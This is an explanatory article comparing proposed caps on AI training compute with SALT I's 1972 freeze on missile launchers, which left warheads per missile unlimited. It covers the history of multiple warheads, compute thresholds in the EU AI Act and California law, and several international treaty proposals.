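# Caps on AI compute and the precedent of multiple-warhead missiles under SALT I

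## Background: what SALT I counted and what a compute cap would count

A compute cap is a proposed rule that would limit how much computation AI developers could use to train a model, or how many of the chips that do the computing they could hold. Arms control offers an older example of a limit on one ingredient of a dangerous capability. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added warheads over the following years. A compute cap might fail in a similar way if developers learned to build more capable models with the computation it allows.

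### Launchers, missiles and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and their first round, SALT I, ended in Moscow in May 1972. The offensive weapons at issue were ballistic missiles, which are rockets that burn their engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coast to their targets. The launcher is the underground silo that holds an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or the tube that holds a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). "Intercontinental" meant a range greater than the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the continental Soviet Union. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, or SALT II, gives that distance as 5,500 kilometres.

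A launcher normally holds one missile, but a country can own more missiles than launchers. Some Soviet missiles rose out of the silo before their engines fired, so the silo could be reused. In *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, Lowenthal (1982) reported that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly Soviet crews could reload such a silo.

A missile carries its payload at the top. The warhead is the nuclear explosive, and it travels inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it from the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. Negotiators often used "warhead" and "reentry vehicle" interchangeably. Throw-weight is the weight of the whole payload, which under the SALT II definition includes the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences. A missile with more throw-weight can carry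 more warheads of a given size, or larger ones. Lowenthal gives the combined throw-weight of Soviet ICBMs in 1982 as about 9.95 million pounds, against 2.2 million for American ICBMs.

Early ballistic missiles carried a single warhead. American engineers then produced the multiple reentry vehicle, or MRV, which Time's *Busload of Megatons* described as a fairly crude device that drops three unguided warheads in a cluster. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), which several US departments prepared for the White House before the SALT talks, counted the three warheads of a Polaris A-3 submarine missile as one because they land around one target.

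A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, sends its warheads to separate targets. After the main rocket stages burn out and drop away, a small upper stage called the bus remains, with its own guidance computer and thrusters. Mozley, in *Science & Global Security*, describes the bus as the system that places the reentry vehicles on their final, individual trajectories. It adjusts its speed and direction until a released warhead would coast to the first target, then releases one. Its thrusters shift it onto a slightly different path, which leads to the second target, and it releases the next warhead. The process repeats until the bus is empty. Each warhead still has thousands of kilometres to coast, so a small change in velocity at release moves the point of impact a long way. SALT II defines reentry vehicles as independently targetable if some device steers them to separate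 aim points along unrelated paths.

A silo looks the same from above whether or not its missile is MIRVed. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, and one version of the Soviet SS-18 carried ten. The number of warheads affects who gains from striking first, as well as how much is destroyed. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and is worse off after the exchange. With ten warheads on a missile, the attacker can threaten five silos with that one missile. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* made this its central criticism of SALT I's method. It argued that rough equality in missiles had reduced the danger of surprise attack, and that multiple warheads would give the advantage back to the attacker even if both sides had equal forces.

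### Why the negotiators counted launchers

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, together with a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. It entered into force that October for five years. Neither country could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. Each could add submarine launch tubes up to a ceiling of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but above a stated baseline it had to retire an older launcher for every new tube. Both countries could still modernise and replace the missiles themselves. They agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, which partly limited the size of the replacements.

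The Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* calls the accord "a holding action" that gave the parties time to negotiate something more complete. The accord left the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618 ICBM launchers, finished or under construction, and the United States with 1,054. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office attributes the gap to the American lead in technology, including the larger number of American warheads. The accord did not address warhead numbers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, and it left out bombers.

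The decision to count launchers grew out of a long dispute over inspection. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a RAND analyst's paper, recounts that American negotiators had demanded some on-site inspection in nearly every arms discussion since 1946, and that the Soviet Union had usually treated the demand as a pretext for espionage. By 1965 some American officials and experts had concluded that they could do without inspectors if the agreement limited launchers. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the position that the United States outlined to the Soviet Union in 1967 and 1968 limited launchers instead of missiles in order to simplify verification, and relied as much as possible on each country's own means of observation. In 1970 the Soviet Union refused to consider inspection any further in the talks, although it later accepted a limited form of it in an agreement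 on peaceful nuclear explosions. The 1972 agreement relies on "national technical means", which are satellites, radars and other equipment that a country operates without entering the other's territory.

Satellites were good at finding launchers, because a silo takes a large excavation and stays where it is. Pictures from CORONA, an early series of American reconnaissance satellites, were sharp enough to show buildings, submarines and aircraft, though without technical detail about many of them, according to the online magazine The Space Review. Missiles were harder to track, and *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article by an opponent of the later treaty, calls the decision to count launchers instead "a curious kind of convenience". It points out that a camera in orbit cannot see through the roof of a missile factory and that Soviet crews often moved finished missiles at night.

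Warheads on deployed missiles were harder to count. Perry judged that national technical means could generally confirm a limit on the number of weapons, but that their ability to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar one with a single warhead was "nonexistent". Inspectors would have had to go from silo to silo and lift the nose cones, and Perry doubted that even the Americans would have accepted that. Lowenthal agreed that only physical inspection could establish how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, and added that one visit would not be enough, since crews could fit more warheads afterwards. Flight tests revealed much more, because radar could track a bus releasing its payload, but SALT I did not limit the number of warheads.

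Verification was only part of the reason SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads. Lowenthal writes that the launcher limits were "in part" an expression of what the two sides could monitor. The United States was also fitting MIRVs to its missiles during the talks, and a limit on warheads would have cut into its lead. The American negotiators knew that launchers were only a stand-in for strength. In 1969 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had advised that indicators of quality gave a better basis for comparing offensive forces than their size, and it described the two arsenals by warheads and explosive power as well as by launchers. Edward Rowny, an American general who took part in SALT II, objected in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "launchers don't kill" and warheads do.

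### What a compute cap would count

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function performs well. Computers do this through an enormous number of additions and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOPS, with a capital S, stands for floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses limits on both the total compute for a training run and the speed of a cluster of chips.

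The two measures are connected by time. Take 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and suppose that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage of training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens then needs 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about what the imaginary cluster delivers. A developer can therefore estimate the figure before the run begins, and an inspector with access to the records can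 check it by both methods.

That first stage is pretraining. The model reads a very large amount of text and tries to predict each next token, and after every batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, but every answer uses computation, and a user can often get a better answer by letting the model work for longer. Training compute covers pretraining and reinforcement learning but not inference. Much of the policy work has focused on pretraining. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI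 Development*, use the size of the pretraining run as their example of something to limit, but note that agreements may in future have to deal with inference or with the training that follows pretraining.

Compute appeals to regulators because it can be measured, whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities will miss dangers no one has thought to test for. They call compute an indirect but objective proxy that a government can act on before the model exists. Compute has long tracked the frontier of the field. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute behind the leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or roughly 4.5 times a year.

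It is also expensive and hard to get. Developers train frontier models on AI chips, processors built to perform many of these operations at once. These chips have sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the cluster in the example would cost hundreds of millions, excluding electricity and buildings. A few companies design the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Scher and Thiergart see this narrow supply chain as a reason to track chips from the factory onwards, since covert data centres may be hard to find and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

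Missiles were easiest to count in their silos, which were visible from above, because American observers had no access to the factories. Chips are easiest to count where they are made, and may be hard to find once someone has hidden them in an ordinary building. A chip count also doesn't directly show what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to establish this, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

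### Caps and triggers

Rules that refer to compute can be caps or triggers. A compute cap forbids training runs above a set limit. The "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose is a cap, and one version would build the limit into the chips so that a cluster could not complete a larger run. A compute trigger, as in the European Union's AI Act, lets developers exceed a threshold if they accept certain duties, such as reporting the run to a regulator or testing the model for certain risks. If better methods allow a powerful model to be trained with less compute than the threshold, the regulator no longer gets automatic notice of it. Under a cap, the same improvement means the agreement permits a model it was perhaps meant to prevent. SALT I was a cap, since neither government could add an ICBM silo by declaring it to the other, so the comparison with AI applies most directly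 to compute caps.

Both kinds of cap have the same arithmetic underneath:

**total = counted units × yield per unit**

SALT I counted launchers, and the yield, in the sense used here, was the number of warheads on each. A force of 1,000 silos holds 1,000 warheads if every missile carries one and 3,000 if every missile carries three. A compute cap would count FLOP or chips, and the yield would be the capability that developers get out of them. Capability can't be counted the way warheads can, so multiplying units by yield is less exact, but the yield can be measured by how much computation a given result requires. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, the yield has doubled, and a developer at the cap can build what would earlier have taken twice the permitted amount. An agreement that limits only the number of units leaves the yield free to grow. How fast does the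 yield grow in AI, and could a compute cap still hold down total capability?

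## How warheads multiplied while launchers were frozen

The number of warheads per launcher rose quickly. Once the United States had finished fitting its first generation of MIRVs, its 1,710 launchers could send warheads to about four times as many separate targets as before. The Soviet Union started later and achieved a similar increase. However, American officials had planned most of their own increase before Nixon signed the Interim Agreement, so it can't be attributed simply to the freeze.

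### The ceilings

The ban on new ICBM silos set no total, so each side was limited to the silos it already had or was building. The United States had 1,054, all of them finished, according to the American commentary on the *Interim Agreement*. The Soviet figure of 1,618 was an American estimate, and not all historians use it. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives 1,607. An American intelligence estimate, republished by The Black Vault, put the number in operation on 1 October 1972 at 1,527, so roughly ninety of the permitted Soviet silos were presumably still unfinished.

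The treaty text reproduced in NTI's *SALT I* gives starting figures of 656 submarine launch tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. It also limits the two countries to 44 and 62 modern missile submarines, respectively. The United States could trade in its 54 old Titan missiles for new tubes, which would take it from 656 tubes to its ceiling of 710. Its launcher total would stay at 1,710 whether or not it did so. The corresponding Soviet total was 1,618 + 740 = 2,358.

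The negotiators did not limit the number of warheads on replacement missiles, although they knew how to write such a limit. In an agreed interpretation of the companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they promised not to develop, test or deploy an interceptor with more than one independently guided warhead.

The restriction on silo size only weakly limited offensive forces. American negotiators wanted a common definition of a "heavy" missile, but the Soviet delegation refused, so the Americans recorded their own definition in a unilateral statement. Soviet engineers also found ways to make better use of a silo. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, described one to Nixon in March 1973. The missile that became the SS-18 had an extra stage that popped it out of the silo, which let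 it carry a heavier payload.

### From first test to deployment

The American MIRV programme was seven years old when the freeze began. President Johnson authorised it in January 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add firepower. On 16 August 1968 the Air Force launched the first Minuteman III from a silo at Cape Kennedy, Florida, and it flew about 5,000 miles to its target area near Ascension Island, according to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch*. The New Zealand Press Association's *Multiple-Warhead Missile Tests* reported that the Defense Department had scheduled the first flight of Poseidon, the Navy's new submarine missile, for the same week. By June 1969 the Air Force had flown seven Minuteman tests with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the following year, Kieninger writes.

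Deployment followed quickly and needed no new silos. A missile wing at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota began converting its Minuteman I facilities in January 1970. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *50th anniversary first Minuteman III placed on alert at Minot*, the first Minuteman III was in its silo on 17 April and on alert on 19 August. The SALT delegations began full negotiations in Vienna that April. Poseidon went to sea in 1971. American MIRVs had been on alert for 21 months when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement.

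The Soviet MIRV programme was well behind the American one, but American officials expected it. In June 1969 the CIA detected the first "footprints" of Soviet work on MIRVs. That month the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the large SS-9 missile could carry eight of them by 1978. Schlesinger told the March 1973 meeting that the Soviet Union had still not tested a MIRV, and that he expected the first deployment about two and a half years after the first test. The tests began that summer. Kieninger dates the first deployments to 1974, so the interval was shorter than Schlesinger had expected.

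The Soviet Union put its MIRVs on three new missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. *MIRV* (Buchonnet, 1976), a classified history from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, lists them together. According to a record at the Ford Library, the speaker at an American briefing on the November 1974 Vladivostok summit expected the Soviet programme to reach its full extent only in 1978 or 1979. The five-year Interim Agreement would have expired by then.

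### The American arithmetic

The United States replaced 550 land-based missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. The Navy converted 31 of its 41 missile submarines to carry Poseidon missiles. Each submarine had sixteen tubes, for a total of 496 missiles, and each missile normally carried about ten warheads. The other launchers kept missiles that could attack only one target each, so the three clustered warheads of a Polaris A-3 count as one here.

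| Missiles | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads before MIRV | Separately aimed warheads after MIRV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Other land-based missiles | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Polaris | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The average number of warheads per launcher rises from 1 to about 4.25. Poseidon accounts for 4,464 of the 5,564 additional warheads, or 80 per cent, although it uses fewer launchers than Minuteman III.

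Official papers from 1972 support the table's land-based figures. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for the Moscow summit, Kissinger's office expected Minuteman III to raise the force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100, close to the table's 2,154. The office also calculated that fitting MIRVs to the rest of the Minuteman force would add nearly 1,000 more. Minuteman III made up 550 of the planned 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so two extra warheads on each of the other 450 would add 900.

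The submarine figure is less certain, because the number of warheads a missile can carry depends on how far it has to fly. According to the same notes, the submarine force could carry another 1,500 to 2,000 warheads at a shorter range, or three or four more on each Poseidon. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, gave a lower total than the table's in a June 1972 letter to Ronald Reagan. He wrote that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. An average of a little over seven warheads per Poseidon, instead of ten, would explain the difference.

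The growth in missile warheads is not visible in the size of the whole American stockpile, which includes bombs and short-range battlefield weapons. The stockpile held about 26,000 warheads in 1970, 27,500 in 1975, 24,000 in 1980 and 23,000 in 1985, because the government was retiring older weapons of other kinds while it added warheads to missiles. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile for the same four years are about 12,000, 19,000, 30,000 and 39,000. Much of that rise came from weapons that SALT I did not cover, so the number of warheads per launcher is a better measure of what happened under the freeze.

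### The Soviet arithmetic

The Soviet Union had more launchers and much larger missiles, so it had more room to grow. Schlesinger gave the National Security Council two projections. If Soviet engineers matched American technology and used all their throw-weight, they could put 20 small warheads on each missile of the SS-9 class and six on each of the SS-11 class, for a total of about 12,000. He thought it likelier that they would choose fewer and more powerful warheads, with 12 on the large missile and three on the small one. With roughly 300 large launchers and 1,000 small ones, the likelier case comes to

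300 × 12 + 1,000 × 3 = 6,600 warheads.

Either projection could have come true without violating the Interim Agreement. Kieninger reports that the Soviet Union later added about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and that some intelligence projections reached 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The actual number was close to Schlesinger's likelier case. When the two governments exchanged data in September 1990 for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Soviet Union declared 6,612 warheads on 1,398 ICBM launchers, an average of 4.7 per launcher. It had about 200 fewer launchers than in 1972.

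The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* explains that this growth worried American planners because a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could now destroy most of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. When Kissinger later proposed letting the Soviet Union have more launchers if the United States could have more MIRVed ones, Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, dismissed the idea. He held that a lead in MIRVs meant nothing if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw-weight. Even a count of warheads per launcher therefore left out part of what each side cared about.

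### Did the freeze speed up the build-up?

The dates show that the freeze did not create MIRV, but it may have led governments to put more warheads on their missiles, or to do so sooner, because they could no longer add launchers. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had warned of this in June 1969, when he told the National Security Council that by leaving some weapons out of an agreement "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, wrote to Nixon in May 1971 that simple ceilings on missile numbers would open a new competition in MIRVs. Kieninger, who uses Smith's phrase as a title, concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race."

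The American record only modestly supports that conclusion. The warheads in the table were on order before the signing, and Kissinger's staff counted them as a settled programme in May 1972. Fitting MIRVs to the other 450 Minuteman missiles would have been the cheapest response to a ceiling on launchers. The staff held this in reserve as a reply to extensive Soviet deployment, and the Minuteman III force stayed at 550 into the 1980s. MIRV deployment also continued after the ABM Treaty removed one of its main justifications, the need to overwhelm a large Soviet defence. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptor launchers at each. The programme seems to have had enough momentum that neither treaty changed it much.

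Kieninger has a better case for other weapons. He argues that the agreement forced the administration to put more money into strategic forces, and the documents show officials using SALT to justify new weapons. The briefing notes included a request for Congress to strongly support the B-1 bomber and the submarine later named Trident. Kissinger told the March 1973 meeting that the United States had won the first agreement only because it had an active missile-defence programme to bargain with, and would need similar programmes for the next one. But Nixon complained at the same meeting that "euphoria" over SALT was leading senators to cut defence spending. Evidently, both sides of the budget debate could use the agreement to support their arguments.

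The timing of Soviet missile tests suggests but does not prove that the launcher freeze encouraged the Soviet Union to build MIRVs. Schlesinger reported three new Soviet ICBMs in testing, two of which had first flown after May 1972. The third had flown before the signing, and a new missile takes years to design, so work on all three must have begun during the talks or earlier. The ceiling on launchers did make each extra warhead per launcher more valuable to Soviet planners, but they had a strong reason to want MIRVs even without a ceiling, because the United States already had them.

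### MIRV as a condition of the agreement

There is much more evidence that the American government accepted the freeze because it did not restrict MIRV. Nixon told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRV was the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line." The briefing notes recommend the agreement because it interrupts Soviet programmes and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)." They also describe it as "tailored to our strategic position and our force structure." In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

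In private, at the March 1973 meeting, Nixon asked whether the agreement was stopping the United States from doing anything it ought to do. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was not. Kissinger told the group that the United States had given the Soviet Union advantages in quantity "in return for our qualitative advantage." Both sides had accepted a limit on the number of launchers and kept the freedom to improve what each launcher could deliver.

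In the notes, Kissinger's staff gave a different account of how MIRV came to be left out. They wrote that the United States had tried to limit it and that Soviet counterproposals had amounted to a refusal. Kieninger argues that the American offer of April 1970, which included a ban on flight tests, was a gesture to Congress. He writes that Nixon and Kissinger added a demand for on-site inspection because they knew the Soviet government would refuse. His account fits better with what Nixon had said in private six months earlier. But the Soviet Union also had its own reason to refuse. American engineers had finished testing their MIRVs by the summer of 1970, so a ban on tests after that would have preserved the American lead.

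An agreement that restricted MIRVs may have been possible. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, McCloy's committee and a group of scientists who advised Kissinger all favoured a ban. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, acknowledged in June 1969 that a ban would be in the American interest, but he had changed his mind by September. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for a halt to the deployment of new offensive and defensive weapons. Smith had drafted a broader proposal to "stop where we are," which covered launchers, MIRVs and missile defences together. Nixon forbade Smith to present it, so it is unknown whether the Soviet government would have accepted it. Nixon and his closest advisers insisted on leaving MIRVs unrestricted because they wanted to keep the American lead.

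The American lead in MIRVs lasted only a few years, and Kissinger changed his mind about limiting them. At the March 1973 meeting he called Nixon's refusal to limit MIRV in 1969 "a very wise decision." But in a telephone call that month he told Alexis Johnson, Smith's successor as chief negotiator, that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem." In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger later admitted to Schlesinger that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

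At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what "a MIRVed world" would mean. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) treats this as the closest he came to second-guessing his record, and notes that he told the Senate something similar in 1979. His regret was about the period when American MIRVs were still in testing or just entering service, two years or more before the signing. It is evidence against the decision to leave MIRVs out of the talks, but little evidence about whether a freeze on launchers was worth having once that decision had been made.

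### The launchers that the Soviet Union did not build

The case for the freeze rests on what the Soviet Union might otherwise have built. According to Russian Life (2007), its ICBM force grew by some 200 a year during the SALT I talks, from around 1,000 to around 1,500, while the American force had not grown since 1967. Kissinger's staff warned that Soviet shipyards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year, and that the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement capped the Soviet fleet at 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The United States gave up very little in return. According to the essay in Time, the American totals were exactly those the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control.

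MIRV strengthens this defence. Five more years at 200 silos a year would have given the Soviet Union another 1,000 launchers. Those launchers would have added 1,000 warheads if they carried one each, or about 4,700 at the average Soviet load of 1990. A ceiling on launchers prevents more warheads when each launcher can carry more of them, provided that the other side would really have built the launchers.

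That proviso is the weak point. A critic of the agreement complained to the Senate in 1972 that its defenders compared the agreed levels with presumed ones and ignored the levels at the start of the talks, when the Soviet force was much smaller (testimony reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). Kissinger's staff conceded that the Soviet Union may not have intended to exceed its present numbers. The intelligence estimate of October 1972 similarly concluded that, for land-based missiles, the large deployment programmes of the 1960s "have now run their course." Schlesinger nevertheless told Nixon five months later that SALT I had slowed the Soviet expansion.

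The freeze should probably be judged separately for silos and submarines. Soviet silo construction may have been ending anyway, in which case the freeze mainly insured the United States against a new programme. Submarine construction was still going strong, and the limit on it was loose. The Soviet Union had 516 submarine tubes in operation in October 1972 and could go to 950, an increase of 84 per cent. The freeze did constrain the last 210 tubes, because each required retiring an older launcher, but it did not limit how many warheads the new missiles could carry.

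## Compute limits in law and in treaty proposals

The main laws that refer to training compute use it to trigger legal requirements rather than to cap it. Compute caps appear in proposals for international treaties, which differ by a factor of 1,000 in where they set the cap. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than the threshold in California's law.

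### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two best-known thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute, including any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may still sell the model and may contest the presumption. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

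European legislators expected developers to get more capability from each unit of compute over time. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the European figure. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report on each new model above the threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents involving such models. It must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the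 evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the New York and Illinois thresholds also trigger duties rather than cap compute. At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

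The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips in the background section performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is between the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and the SB 53 threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The cluster's owner would have to notify the European Commission about the resulting model, but SB 53 would not cover it.

### Caps in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four deal mainly with verification and leave the compute threshold open. The other four forbid training above a stated number of FLOP. They are the "Compute Pause Button", by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre; and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*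 (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The last is the strictest. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
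| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s |

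Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. At that rate, the speed limits in the table from Miotti and colleagues would require a license for anything above roughly 100 H100s and forbid anything above 10,000. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher.

A limit on speed can be stricter than the limit on total compute that accompanies it. Under the terms of *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second would need a little over three years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Few developers would wait that long for one model, so the speed limit would usually stop them well before the total did. At Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the same computation would take 116 days.

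Miotti and colleagues also propose one licence without a FLOP threshold. It covers modifications to existing models and depends on whether the change makes the model more capable.

### The MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Developers could train models with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, they would have to report each run in advance, give the coalition's technical body supervised access to the code and data, and use only approved training methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft forbids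 training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine.

The draft separately bans the use of more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train a pretrained model, including any model that exists when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, so the draft limits how much anyone can improve them.

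The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, and governments would have 120 days to move such groups there. To stop owners from passing off one large cluster as several small ones, the definition covers chips that share a site, are linked by fast networks or work together on one task. The draft limits their combined memory too.

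The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Using 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of that speed, so 16 chips deliver

16 × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second.

At this rate they reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Someone with an undeclared set of 16 could quickly train a small model but would take far longer to break the ban. Any gain in algorithmic efficiency proportionally shortens the time needed to reach a given capability.

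Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few private individuals. It could hardly go much lower, however, because inspectors would already struggle to find clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, one with 10,000 probably would be too, and one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view from the physical evidence. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100s. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with no cooling equipment outside to distinguish it from an ordinary commercial installation.

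### Why the MIRI draft counts FLOP

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to the capabilities of the finished model, but no one can confidently predict those before training. They chose to limit FLOP instead, because it is fairly easy to measure and the performance of existing models gives some guide to which amounts are safe. They acknowledge that this guide holds only for the training methods of mid-2025.

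The MIRI draft sets its limit slightly below the state of the art to leave a margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft places near the frontier of August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. The draft's precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships were low enough that the naval powers had to scrap dozens. SALT I had no comparable margin, since it let each country keep every launcher it already had. The MIRI draft is also easier to revise. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, and the change would last for thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to extend it.

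Scher and colleagues combine the cap with a ban on research into better training methods, because they argue that a limit on compute alone would let AI improve through better algorithms. This is essentially the reasoning behind the MIRV comparison, but when they discuss chips, they instead cite SALT I for its rule against interfering with national technical means of verification.

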